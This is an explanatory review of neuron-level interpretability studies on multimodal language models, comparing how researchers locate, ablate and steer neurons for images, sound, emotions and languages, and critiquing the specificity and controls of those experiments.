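The MMLU scores are also suspiciously low. Guessing among four options would score about 0.25, so a score of 0.01 suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers rather than that it lost its knowledge of the subject. The VocalSound scores of 0.15 and 0.19 are close to the 0.17 expected from guessing among six types. The model could still transcribe most of an audiobook, so the masked neurons cannot be necessary for all language.

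Qwen2-VL shows a similar lack of specificity. The mask from image captions lowered its MMLU score from 0.69 to 0.52, whereas the mask from MMLU itself lowered it only to 0.59. The mask from MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short videos, lowered the video score from 0.51 to 0.32, but it had a larger effect on TextVQA, which tests reading text in pictures, lowering that score from 0.90 to 0.38.

In one captioning experiment, Huang and colleagues masked the text, special and image neurons separately. Performance fell further as they masked more modalities, but each added modality also adds neurons to the mask, and captioning needs both the picture and the instruction. A test of specificity would mask only the image neurons during a text-only task and check that performance barely changes.

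The damage depends strongly on how neurons are scored and selected. Huang and colleagues combined ten versions of MINER's importance score with four selection rules. The performance scores they report appear to be for TextVQA, since the score without masking is again 0.90. Most of the 40 resulting masks had little effect, with 28 leaving the score at 0.85 or higher and only three bringing it below 0.80. The most damaging mask, which used an equal mix of mean and maximum activation with no fixed share for any layer or modality, reduced the score to 0.17, while random masks always gave 0.89 or 0.90.

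Small changes to the data used to build the mask can also undo the effect. The MSVD-QA mask brought Qwen2-VL's average down to 0.25, but a mask built from both MSVD-QA and image captions left it at 0.50. Huang and colleagues suspect that the repetitive captioning prompt is the cause.

### What counts as a visual neuron?

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) asked whether each neuron responds to image tokens, text tokens or both. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions and kept the 50 examples that drew the strongest response from each of the model's 352,256 neurons. They measured the response at the output of the activation function, which in LLaVA's gated layers is the gate.

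They then rescaled each neuron's activations so that its maximum was 10 and negative values became 0. An example counted as visual if more than four image tokens scored above 2, as text if more than two text tokens scored above 3, and as multimodal if it met both conditions. Examples that met neither were labeled "unknown". The next table shows how many neurons had more than 80% of their examples in one category.

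| Type | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No clear type | 69.2% | 69.5% |

In both models, more than two-thirds of the neurons don't clearly fit any type. Some neurons respond almost only to pictures, but they sit at one end of a continuum, and how many there are depends on the thresholds.

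Xu and colleagues removed only the unknown neurons, not the visual, text or multimodal ones, so their work doesn't show whether LLaVA needs its visual neurons to interpret images. Removing the 3.2% most clearly classed as unknown lowered accuracy on 1,000 questions about pictures from 65.6% to 64.1%, compared with 62.9% for equally many random neurons. Removing 14.6% lowered it to 58.9%, compared with 54.3% for random neurons. The unknown neurons therefore matter less than average but still contribute to accuracy. Random removal measurably lowered accuracy even at 3.2%, a share not much larger than the 2% that had no effect in the MINER experiments.

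In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use similar names for something else. They asked a model about the same fact in three ways: naming the person or thing without a picture, showing a picture and asking about "the person in the image", and doing both. For each version, they ranked neurons by Pan and colleagues' contribution score, which measures how far a neuron pushes the model towards the answer word at the last position.

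In InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, the overlap between the top 1,000 neurons for the named and pictured versions was only 0.022. The overlap between those for the pictured version and the version with both cues was about 0.93. In Qwen-VL, the overlap between the named and pictured versions was higher, at around 0.3.

A visual neuron in this sense is one that helps write the answer when the question depends on a picture. It need not respond to image tokens. The last token of the prompt is text in all three versions. The labels "visual neuron" in Xu's study, "image neuron" in MINER and "visual neuron" here could therefore refer to three different sets of neurons in the same model.

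Fu and colleagues conclude that a model keeps its knowledge of a person or thing in separate pathways for each modality. They use this to explain why a fact edited through picture questions sometimes reverts when the user asks in text alone. But their editing experiments only partly fit this conclusion. They adjusted the output weights of one set of selected neurons until the model gave the new fact, then did the same with the other set, and recorded the results after each step.

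| Neurons edited so far | New fact given in text-only questions | New fact given in questions with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, text neurons | 88.71% | 60.70% |
| InstructBLIP, visual neurons | 86.72% | 84.03% |
| LLaVA, text neurons | 65.94% | 25.83% |
| LLaVA, visual neurons | 63.88% | 88.52% |

Editing InstructBLIP's visual neurons changed its text-only answers about as often as its answers about pictures, even though its visual and text neurons barely overlap. If the two pathways were separate, the text-only answers should not have changed. Editing only LLaVA's text neurons gave results closer to what separate pathways would produce, but editing its visual neurons still changed most text-only answers. The neurons that contribute most to each kind of answer can therefore be almost entirely different while the knowledge behind them is partly shared.

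It is also unclear how much the choice of neurons mattered. The comparison of editing locations included the neurons for the combined version and the union of the text and visual sets, but not random neurons. With enough training, editing 1,000 random neurons might also teach a model one new fact.

### Neurons for emotions, animals and languages

Unlike MINER, the audio-language studies compare a mask's effect on the ability it should impair with its effect on abilities it should spare. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman found emotion-sensitive neurons whose deactivation mainly harmed recognition of the corresponding emotion. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to four tasks and looked for neurons that respond to the same attribute in both audio and text.

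To find the neurons for "angry", they gave a model angry speech in one run and a sentence such as "The speaker feels angry" in another. They measured the whole gated product, averaged it over the tokens of the recording or the sentence, and subtracted the average for the other labels:

s(n, c) = mean activation for label c − average of the means for all other labels

Subtracting keeps neurons from scoring high just because they are highly active on every input. Lin and colleagues made one list of the top-scoring neurons for sound and another for text. They call the neurons on both lists cross-modal concept neurons.

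They tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, using text answers only. The tasks were to recognise emotion, animal sounds, a speaker's gender and the language spoken, with 500 recordings for each. When the lists contained 100 or 200 neurons, an angry voice shared more neurons with a sentence about anger than with a sentence about, say, fear. This difference between matching and mismatching labels was significant in all nine combinations of model and task that could be tested. Gender could not be tested because it has only two labels.

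Cosine similarity between whole activation vectors hardly revealed this. Label agreement explained less than 10% of the variation in cosine similarity in every case, compared with 9% to 92% of the variation in neuron overlap. Most of each vector has nothing to do with the label, so the few neurons that distinguish one emotion from another barely affect the vector's overall direction.

To test whether the models relied on these neurons, Lin and colleagues switched off the sets for all of a task's labels together and gradually enlarged the sets. The table gives the number of neurons they had to switch off before accuracy on that task fell by more than 10% and stayed down, followed by the number that caused the same lasting drop on the other three tasks.

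| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 1,745 / 36,014 | 984 / 123,275 | 5,973 / 5,973 |
| Emotion | 1,618 / 71,812 | 5,862 / 180,203 | 10,336 / 26,763 |
| Gender | 1,255 / 264,115 | 74,073 / 251,664 | 317 / 93,948 |
| Spoken language | 3,817 / 107,461 | 19,538 / 102,782 | 5,430 / 5,430 |

In ten of the twelve cases, accuracy on the chosen task declined first, often by a wide margin. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition passed the 10% mark after about 1,600 deactivations, while the other tasks passed it only after about 72,000. Random sets of neurons had to be much larger to do the same damage. These results are firmer than a fall in an average score because there is a range of mask sizes at which one ability clearly declines while three comparable ones hold up. Lin and colleagues also chose the neurons using different recordings from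 those in the test.

One of the ten cases is weak because Audio Flamingo 3's gender result held in only 39% of resamples of the test questions. Both failures occurred in DeSTA2.5-Audio. This model receives a transcript of any speech along with the recording, and the transcript could reveal the spoken language without audio neurons. Animal clips almost never have a transcript, though, so something else must explain the failure on animal sounds. The model also differs from the other two in its backbone, which its developers left frozen when they added audio.

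The second test was steering. While a model processed one kind of recording, Lin and colleagues shifted the selected neurons by the difference between their activations for two written labels. For 18 of 24 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and seven in DeSTA2.5-Audio, this produced the target answer significantly more often than steering any of five random sets of neurons. In one of the strongest cases, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "happy" for 100% of silent recordings, compared with 20% without steering. The most effective random set reached 45%, so a comparison with the unsteered model alone would have overstated how much the choice of neurons mattered.

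All the recordings come from one benchmark, SAKURA, and the text for each label consists of five template sentences. All four tasks use sound, so the results concern specificity to an attribute, not to a modality. They suggest that candidate "emotion neurons" are more likely to pass a causal test than candidate "audio neurons".

### What can a total collapse show?

Some experiments that deactivate neurons reduce a model's score to zero. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a result from comparing vision-language models with related text-only models. The main pair was Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose weights correspond because both derive from the same language model.

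They use "neuron" more broadly than the other studies, to mean any single row or column of a weight matrix, including the attention matrices. A unit qualified if removing it changed the model's output embedding by more than a threshold on every question in a mathematics sample. Of the 6,312 units that qualified in at least one of the two models, 4,703 (74.5%) qualified in both. Most were in the matrices that compute attention keys, so this overlap is weak evidence about feed-forward neurons.

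Deactivating the shared units reduced the score on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about pictures, to 0.0 in three vision-language models. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units from the same layers and matrices did less harm. Cui and colleagues conclude that the shared units are necessary for multi-step inference and specific to it.

The score of zero supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) found that masking five neurons at the gate made LLaVA-1.5-7B produce nothing but end-of-text markers. Masking the same five neurons had this effect with pictures of ten kinds of object, including dogs, sofas and trains, and also when the prompt contained no picture. Masking five random neurons had a negligible effect.

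This broken model would also score 0.0 on tests of mathematics, captioning or translation. The collapse to zero therefore shows that the model needs the five neurons to answer, but not what they contribute or whether they are specific to the task being tested.

Cui and colleagues' selection rule is likely to pick general-purpose units, because it requires a unit to matter for every problem in the sample but doesn't check whether the unit matters less for prompts that involve no inference. They take similar trends on a wider set of benchmarks as further support, but a general breakdown of the model would produce the same pattern.

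In another experiment, which bears more directly on inference, they moved the shared units of Qwen2.5-VL-7B part of the way towards the weights of the mathematics model. Its MathVista score with step-by-step answers rose from 48.8 to 53.3, while its scores on two broader perception tests stayed the same or rose slightly. The effect was modest elsewhere, and three of the five models tested gained less than one point.

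Scores above zero can also be informative. Before the final collapse, Lu and colleagues found that the models' captions matched the pictures less well and contained stray word fragments, although perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, had barely risen. When they instead masked 17% to 30% of LLaVA's vision encoder, the model wrote fluent captions that no longer matched the picture. Reading a model's output usually shows whether the damage affected its image processing or its writing, which a score alone may not show.

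The number of neurons whose loss causes a collapse is hard to compare across models. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by the size of their activations alone, but ranked InstructBLIP's by activation multiplied by gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's error is to the neuron. Some of the difference between the models could therefore come from the ranking. The number also varies within a model. InstructBLIP collapsed after losing about 1,200 gate neurons for pictures of cars, but 10,600 for pictures of trains. They also note that their method finds a set of neurons sufficient for collapse, which need not be the smallest one.

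These experiments suggest another explanation for the MINER results. A 2% mask in a model of LLaVA's size contains about 7,000 neurons. If Qwen2-VL has a few neurons with very large activations, like LLaVA's five, MINER's mean and maximum scores would tend to select them on almost any dataset. Those few neurons could then cause much of the damage that is attributed to the whole mask. Researchers could test this by leaving the few neurons with the largest activations switched on and applying the rest of the mask. This explanation cannot account for all the results, because Qwen2-Audio could still transcribe speech under masks that ruined its other scores.

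### Why do the studies disagree about depth?

Researchers place the important neurons at very different depths.

| Study | What earns a neuron a high score | Where most of the neurons are |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | frequent or large activation on one modality's tokens | shallow layers, with a few in the last ones |
| Xu and colleagues, visual and text neurons | strong responses to one kind of token only | early and middle layers |
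| Xu and colleagues, multimodal neurons | strong responses to both kinds | late layers |
| Fu and colleagues | a large push towards the answer word | deep in LLaVA and Qwen-VL; for picture questions, shallower in InstructBLIP |
| Lin and colleagues | extra activity for one attribute, in sound and text | late layers |
| Lu and colleagues, LLaVA | large activation | layers 1 and 30, counting 32 layers from zero |

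Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish neurons for a modality from neurons for a concept. In the first layers, a token's vector is still close to what the image encoder or word embedding supplied, so pictures and words should be easy to tell apart. Near the output, the model is preparing an answer, which should be the same for an angry voice and the written word "angry". Xu and colleagues found both patterns with a single procedure in LLaVA and InternVL2.5, so the difference is unlikely to come only from the choice of method.

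The choice of score still affects which neurons rank highest. The contribution score that Fu and colleagues borrowed favours late layers. MINER has a different bias because it compares raw activations across layers. Suppose a neuron in layer 2 has a mean activation of 8.0 on image tokens and 7.8 on text tokens, and a neuron in layer 20 has means of 0.6 and 0. Ranking by mean activation puts the early neuron ahead for both modalities, even though it hardly distinguishes them. Ranking by the difference between the two means puts the late neuron ahead, 0.6 to 0.2.

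If activations are larger in some layers, those layers will fill a MINER mask. Two of MINER's four selection rules avoid this by giving every layer the same share of the mask, but the mask then can't show how the neurons are distributed across layers. Activation size probably doesn't fully explain the shallow neurons, because Xu and colleagues rescaled each neuron to its own maximum and still found that visual neurons were most common in early and middle layers.

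Results also differ between models. Fu and colleagues applied the same score to three models and found shallower neurons for picture questions only in InstructBLIP. They attribute this to its Q-Former, a module that condenses the image features before the language model receives them. That is plausible, but they did not test the Q-Former's role separately, and InstructBLIP differs from the other two models in other ways too.

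Even when two groups find modality neurons at similar depths, they can interpret the finding in opposite ways. Huang and colleagues take the many modality neurons in shallow layers as a sign that the modalities converge there. Xu and colleagues take a similar pattern to mean that the early layers still process each modality separately and the late layers combine them. Counting neurons cannot show which interpretation is correct. A more direct test would be to mask equal numbers of early and late neurons, then compare the damage to tasks that use one modality with the damage to tasks that combine them.

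### Can different neurons do the same damage?

A causal test shows that a set of neurons matters, but other sets may matter just as much. Suppose neurons P and Q both signal to later layers that a picture contains a dog, and either signal is enough. Deactivating only one of them changes nothing, so a method that removes neurons one at a time would miss both, even though removing them together would stop the model from recognising dogs. If P instead passes the information to Q, which passes it to later layers, deactivating either one stops the information from getting through, so two researchers could identify different neurons as "the dog neuron".

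Lin and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. They compared their cross-modal neurons with an equal number chosen only for their response to sound, and the two sets did about the same damage. But at the point where accuracy began to fall, between 37% and 74% of the cross-modal neurons ranked below every neuron in the second set, so at least that share was not in both. The editing results for InstructBLIP also fit, since changing either of two sets of neurons with little overlap altered most of the model's text-only answers.

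So finding different masks in two models does not prove that the models work differently, because researchers may have found different parts or copies of the same mechanism. If many sets of neurons are sufficient, finding one of them in a new model is also weaker evidence that the original mechanism carried over. It helps to first repeat the selection on several samples of data within one model. If those masks overlap by only half, researchers cannot expect masks from two models to overlap more.

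### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons, called polysemantic, do not have a single function. Among the neurons that Xu and colleagues examined by eye, one visual neuron responded only to lamps, but another responded to people in some pictures and to brackets in others. A multimodal neuron responded to both doughnuts and carrots. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on how broadly one defines a concept. For example, a neuron that responds to "aeroplane" and "airport" could be a neuron for aviation.

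Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe each neuron from its strongest examples, then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other examples. In LLaVA, the descriptions scored on average 0.16 for visual neurons, 0.24 for text neurons and 0.235 for multimodal neurons, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Polysemantic neurons are one possible reason for such low scores, because no short description can cover doughnuts and carrots without covering much else. The prediction step is also crude, because for images it marks whole objects as active or inactive, while real activations vary.

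Polysemantic neurons complicate causal tests, because switching off the doughnut neuron to study doughnuts also removes whatever it contributes for carrots. Such neurons also make modality labels less reliable. One could respond to lamps in pictures and to the first word of a sentence in text. It would be multimodal by its activation counts, even though it would not connect anything in the picture with anything in the text.

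Polysemantic neurons can arise when a layer has more features to represent than it has neurons, so that each feature has to be spread over several neurons and each neuron takes part in several features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes an activation vector x from the model, turns it into a longer list of features f, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

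f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d are learned. In a common version, training minimises the following loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active for any token. Each feature has its own direction, a column of W_d. Ideally, one feature would stand for doughnuts and another for carrots, and a researcher could subtract the doughnut feature's contribution from x without changing how x represents carrots.

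Researchers can apply the localisation scores to features instead of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* does this with a score based on firing probability. Features still need the same causal tests as neurons, with random features as a control.

Autoencoders also introduce problems. The reconstruction is never exact, and the model may use the part it misses, so replacing x with x̂ can lower performance even when no feature has been removed. The researcher chooses the number of features and the value of λ. A small autoencoder might have one feature for pastries where a larger one has separate features for doughnuts and croissants. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts can also learn different features, so autoencoders do not solve the problem of non-uniqueness.

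Multimodal models raise a further difficulty. If an autoencoder is trained mostly on text tokens, it can reach a low overall loss while reconstructing image tokens badly. It might then learn few visual features, even from a layer with a lot of visual information. Researchers would have to check the reconstruction error for each modality separately before comparing features across modalities.

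## Do the methods work when one model takes in images, sound and text?

When a model accepts both pictures and recordings, researchers can select neurons using voices, then switch them off while the model classifies faces. They have done this for emotions, and the neurons mostly had the predicted effect, both from voices to faces and the reverse. These studies read the models' answers as text, so the evidence covers multimodal input but not image or sound output.

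### Emotion neurons from voices and faces

In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao and colleagues used three open models that take in images, speech and text: Google's Gemma-4-12B-it, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The faces came from AffectNet, a database of facial expressions, and the voices from MSP-Podcast, a collection of podcast speech. Both datasets have labels for anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral.

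For each emotion, they selected one mask (a set of neurons) from faces and another from voices. They ranked neurons by ConAct, the margin between a neuron's two best categories, and kept the top 0.5%, or about 2,650 neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni. Zhao and colleagues had chosen 0.5% in the earlier speech-only study because larger masks also harmed recognition of other emotions.

They then tested the masks on 300 new faces and 150 new recordings per emotion. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after deactivation. "Matched" means the mask and the test examples have the same emotion, such as an anger mask tested on angry faces. "Others" is the average change for the remaining emotions.

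| Model and test | Accuracy without a mask | Random masks | Masks from faces: matched / others | Masks from voices: matched / others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, faces | 60.47% | −0.28 | −25.80 / +2.53 | −18.07 / +0.86 |
| MiniCPM, faces | 64.00% | +0.13 | −10.33 / +0.83 | −5.33 / −0.27 |
| Qwen, faces | 48.60% | −1.07 | −10.40 / +0.25 | −7.20 / −0.73 |
| Gemma, voices | 35.87% | −0.40 | −8.54 / +0.83 | −14.94 / +1.36 |
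| MiniCPM, voices | 27.47% | −0.46 | −4.14 / +0.73 | −5.34 / +1.66 |
| Qwen, voices | 36.93% | +0.06 | −7.33 / +1.10 | −11.73 / +1.74 |

In Gemma, masks selected using faces lowered recognition of the matching facial emotion by 25.80 points. Masks selected using voices, without any faces, still lowered it by 18.07 points. Random masks changed accuracy by only 0.28 points. The other two models show the same pattern with smaller effects.

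By contrast, when Zhao and colleagues steered by multiplying the selected gates by 1.5, accuracy on the matching emotion rose in all twelve comparisons, by between 1.80 and 16.46 points, while average accuracy on the other emotions fell slightly. The effects on matching and other emotions were not perfectly separated in every case. The neutral masks had less targeted effects, perhaps because a model recognises a neutral face partly by the lack of evidence for anything else.

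These results show that the method works on models with several input modalities, at least for emotions. Masking anger neurons identified from voices also impairs recognition of angry faces, which is evidence that some neurons are used for both sound and images. The results don't show that such models have separate image neurons and audio neurons.

### How much do voices and faces share?

Masks taken from the other modality had 52% to 78% of the effect of masks taken from the modality being tested. In Gemma's face test, for example, the effect was 18.07 with the other modality's mask and 25.80 with the tested modality's mask, a ratio of 70%. So the two kinds of mask act on partly the same mechanism, but each works best on the modality it came from.

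Noisy neuron selection can't fully explain the difference. The models were worse at recognising voices than faces, so the voice-derived masks probably contain more irrelevant neurons, which could explain why they did less damage on faces. But on voices, they did more damage than the face-derived masks in all three models.

The masks had few neurons in common. Zhao and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both masks by the number in at least one. Masks for different emotions often had an overlap close to zero. Masks for the same emotion overlapped more, but their values were still low.

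Two things could explain why masking largely different neurons does more than half as much damage. The few shared neurons might cause most of it, or many of the neurons in only one mask might matter for both modalities. For example, a neuron in the top 0.4% for voices and the top 0.6% for faces would count as unshared, although it ranks almost equally high on both lists. Masking the shared neurons alone, and then the unshared ones alone, would distinguish these explanations.

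A result about languages suggests that the shared neurons may not matter most. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* compares several ways to combine emotion masks from different languages. In three of four models, keeping only the neurons shared by the masks was the weakest option. In Qwen2.5-Omni, deactivating those neurons moved the emotion-specific score slightly in the wrong direction.

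Some of the earlier findings about depth also carry over. For both faces and voices, emotion neurons are rare in early layers and more common in middle and later ones, much as in the audio-language studies. In Qwen2.5-Omni they form a fairly narrow band in the middle layers, while in Gemma they are more spread out.

Whether the same neurons matter in two models, the strictest kind of carrying over, is a separate question. Two of the models Lin and colleagues studied, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, would suit a test of this. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B, so their feed-forward neurons should correspond by layer and index. Researchers could select emotion neurons in Audio Flamingo 3, which was not part of the study of faces, and switch off the neurons at the same layers and indices in Qwen2.5-Omni while it classifies facial expressions.

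### Could the models recognise the voices?

Guessing among five equally common emotions would give 20% accuracy. The three models scored only 27% to 37% on voices, so they must have got some of the "correctly recognised" recordings used to select neurons right by chance.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose a language model recognises the emotion in a share k of the recordings and guesses evenly among five options for the rest. Its accuracy is then:

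accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 5

MiniCPM's 27.47% gives a k of about 0.09, so guesses would account for about two-thirds of its correct answers (18 of 27 percentage points). For Gemma and Qwen, that share is a little over two-fifths. On faces, it ranges from 14% for MiniCPM to 26% for Qwen. These are only estimates, because real models don't guess evenly, but they show that filtering for correct answers removes much less noise from the voice data than from the face data.

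Lucky guesses would usually make selection less precise rather than create an effect on new recordings, and the voice-derived masks worked despite them. Some of the effects are small, though. MiniCPM fell by 5.34 points, which corresponds to 40 of 750 recordings, few enough for sampling error to matter.

If the filter keeps only angry recordings that the model labelled "anger", their activations can't show whether a neuron responds to the voice or promotes the answer. Angry recordings that the model labelled as sad would show this, because a neuron that responds to angry voices should still be active on them, but one that promotes the answer "anger" should not.

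Deactivation could also produce part of the pattern in the table by making the model answer "anger" less often, regardless of the recording. Accuracy would then fall on angry voices and rise slightly on the others, since the model would mistake fewer of them for anger. Accuracy on other emotions did rise in all six voice comparisons. Steering could have the opposite effect, making the model answer "anger" more often. Researchers could check by counting how often the model answers "anger" when the voice is not angry, before and after the intervention.

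### Emotions or the words for them?

The selected neurons might have more to do with the word "anger" than with angry voices or faces. This would explain why masks transfer between modalities, since both tasks offer the same five words as answer options.

Zhao and colleagues argue against a purely lexical explanation. They shuffled the options for each question and told the model to answer with a letter, so no emotion had a fixed letter and the model never had to write the emotion's name. They also point out that the two sets of neurons came from different datasets and input modalities, yet overlapped most for matching emotions and affected the matching emotion when transferred. They accept that neurons near the output may partly represent the choice between categories.

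Because the model answers with a letter, neurons for writing "anger" are an unlikely cause. Neurons involved in reading the word "anger" among the options could still be the cause, even with the shuffling. The researchers left out instruction tokens when selecting neurons, but the formula for their intervention doesn't exclude those tokens. If the mask also acted on the option words, it could make the correct option harder to identify for both faces and voices.

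Lin and colleagues ran controls for this kind of problem on the emotion neurons that Qwen2.5-Omni shares between sound and text. When they deactivated neurons only at the audio tokens, they had to switch off 12,804 neurons, instead of 1,618, before emotion recognition showed a lasting decline. The number needed to impair the three comparison tasks also rose, from 71,812 to 189,409. Deactivating neurons at other tokens had therefore contributed to the original effect, but deactivating them at the audio tokens alone still affected emotion recognition selectively.

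When steering was repeated on audio tokens only, the selected neurons kept between 54% and 82% of their lead over random neurons.

A further test replaced "angry" with "furious", "happy" with "joyful", and so on in the written sentences to check whether the selection of neurons depended on the exact label. The new and original masks for the same emotion had a mean Jaccard index of 0.52 to 0.53, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for masks for different emotions. In the largest version of this test, switching off the new neurons lowered emotion accuracy by 16.1% of its starting value, close to the 18.6% for the original neurons and well above the maximum of 3.9% for random neurons. The neurons therefore respond to more than one particular word, but they could still be responding only to the linguistic meaning that "angry" and "furious" share.

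Depth does not explain the steering results either. Between 48% and 73% of each emotion's neurons were in the last quarter of the layers, whereas ordinary random masks spread evenly over the model. Lin and colleagues therefore drew random neurons that matched the selected ones in number in each layer, and the selected neurons' lead over these controls was almost unchanged. Deactivation also did not merely break the output, because Qwen2.5-Omni still gave a valid option letter for every question at the point where accuracy began its lasting decline.

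These controls make a purely lexical explanation less likely for emotion neurons in general. But Lin and colleagues did not test images and selected their neurons differently, so the study of faces would still benefit from the same controls. It could, for example, switch off voice-derived neurons only at the image tokens.

Because the model answers with a letter, the tests also don't cover Qwen2.5-Omni's speech generator. Deactivating anger neurons might change how the model labels a voice without changing how angry its own speech sounds.

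### Language neurons in speech and text

Speech and text share less in SeamlessM4T v2, a translation model that accepts and produces both. It has separate encoders for speech and text, followed by one text decoder. Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026), in *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models*, looked for neurons that distinguish German, Spanish, French, Mandarin and Japanese. They used 1,000 sentences per language, each paired with synthetic speech in a single voice so that speaker differences wouldn't affect the results.

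Their definition of a neuron is broader than a feed-forward unit. It includes hidden dimensions in attention, normalisation and convolution modules. They ranked these units by average precision, which measures how well a unit's activation sorts examples of one language ahead of the rest:

AP(n, c) = (1 / M) Σ_r Prec(r)

M is the number of examples in language c. All examples are ranked from highest to lowest activation. The sum runs over the ranks r of the M examples in language c, and Prec(r) is the share of the top r examples that are in that language. Suppose two of four sentences are German. If they rank first and third, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and their average is 0.83. If they rank third and fourth, the average is 0.42.

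This score depends only on the order of the activations and, unlike a firing probability, has no threshold at zero. It therefore also works for modules whose activations have no natural "on" state. A very low score may also identify a unit that becomes less active for one language.

Nakai and colleagues scored the decoder separately at the first, sixth and eleventh output tokens. They had the model translate every language into English to find units that represent the input language. To find units that control the output language, they used transcription, where the output language changes with the input.

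In SeamlessM4T, only 5% to 7% of the units that represent the input language were shared between speech and text, compared with 45% to 47% in Qwen2-Audio. At the first token, 56.6% of the overlap in SeamlessM4T was between speech and text in the same language, compared with 34.6% at the sixth token and 36.8% at the eleventh. An even spread over the five languages would give 20%. More of the later overlap was between different languages, such as French and Spanish or Japanese and Chinese.

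These units are also in different places in the two models. In SeamlessM4T's decoder, they are mainly in self-attention at the first token and mostly in cross-attention after that, which brings information from the encoder to the decoder. In Qwen2-Audio, they stay in the late feed-forward layers. A method that searches only feed-forward neurons, as MINER does, would therefore miss much of what distinguishes languages in SeamlessM4T.

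Nakai and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-Audio shares more because its speech encoder came from Whisper, a speech-recognition model already trained to connect speech with text. They call this speculative. Qwen2-Audio could also look more stable over time because of how it was measured. For SeamlessM4T's decoder, they used the activation at the current token. Their formula for Qwen2-Audio averages activations over the tokens so far, and an average should change less between steps.

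For the causal test, the researchers changed the output language instead of switching units off. They took the 1,000 highest-ranked and 1,000 lowest-ranked units for a target language from transcription and replaced their activations with median values. They then applied the same change while the model repeated a written sentence. They measured success by counting the output tokens in the target language's script, Latin or East Asian.

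| Units selected at | Target script when transcribing speech | Target script when repeating text |
|---|---|---|
| First token | almost none | almost none |
| Sixth token | 68.12% | 26.51% |
| Eleventh token | 81.47% | 40.32% |

Random and middle-ranked units had almost no effect. So units selected from speech can change the language of text output, but the change is about half as strong. Selecting units only at the first token would have suggested that the model had no such control units.

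The script count overstates how well the model switched languages. Nakai and colleagues read a sample of outputs and found that, with the units selected at the sixth and eleventh tokens, half of the outputs from speech had collapsed into repetition. For one German recording, the model wrote Chinese words but put the verb for "hear" at the end of the sentence, as in the German original.

Qwen2-Audio gave weaker results, even though it shared far more units between speech and text. Steering towards Chinese had some effect, but when the researchers tried to turn repeated Japanese text into German, their selected units produced less Latin script than random ones. Sharing many language units therefore doesn't guarantee that researchers can use them to control the output. The results are not contradictory, because the overlap and steering tests use different sets of units.

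This is good evidence that the method can work on a model with separate encoders and a shared decoder, but the amount of sharing may differ in other speech-text models. SeamlessM4T can also produce speech through additional components, but Nakai and colleagues examined only its text output, so their results are not evidence about generated sound.

### Information that the model doesn't use

Researchers can also look for directions in the residual stream instead of individual neurons. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) uses this approach to study why a model sometimes answers differently when it gets the same information as sound and as a picture. Cho and Park tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5 on multiple-choice questions in matching audio and image versions.

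They took the model's vector at the position where it chooses a letter and trained a simple classifier to predict that choice from it. The classifier's weights define three "answer" directions. After removing those directions from the vector, they trained another classifier to predict whether the model would answer the audio and image versions differently. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. Two directions held most of this predictive information.

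They then shifted the vector h along each set of directions:

h′ = h + αBδ

B contains the chosen directions, δ sets the direction of the shift among them, and α sets its size. At about three-quarters of the model's depth, the largest shifts along the answer directions changed 83% to 100% of answers. Equivalent shifts along the disagreement directions had no more effect than random ones. Cho and Park scaled the shifts to the normal variation in each set of directions, because that variation could differ almost ninefold between sets, so unequal step sizes do not explain the result.

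Deactivating a neuron shifts the residual stream in a fixed direction. A neuron could therefore distinguish audio from images very reliably and rank at the top of a localisation list, yet have no noticeable effect on the answer.

Shifts along the answer directions can also make the two modalities disagree. Cho and Park took 60 questions per condition on which the audio and image answers agreed. Shifting only one modality made the answers differ in 77% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 25% when they shifted both. An intervention that harms only audio answers may therefore act on the choice of answer rather than on how the model processes sound. The depth of the intervention helps to distinguish these possibilities, because the same shifts changed at most three answers in 100 in an earlier layer, before the classifier could detect the answer.

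Their findings cover two task families from one benchmark, and a direction can involve thousands of neurons. The findings support using causal tests in models that take several types of input, but they can't show whether neuron masks or findings about particular neurons carry over.

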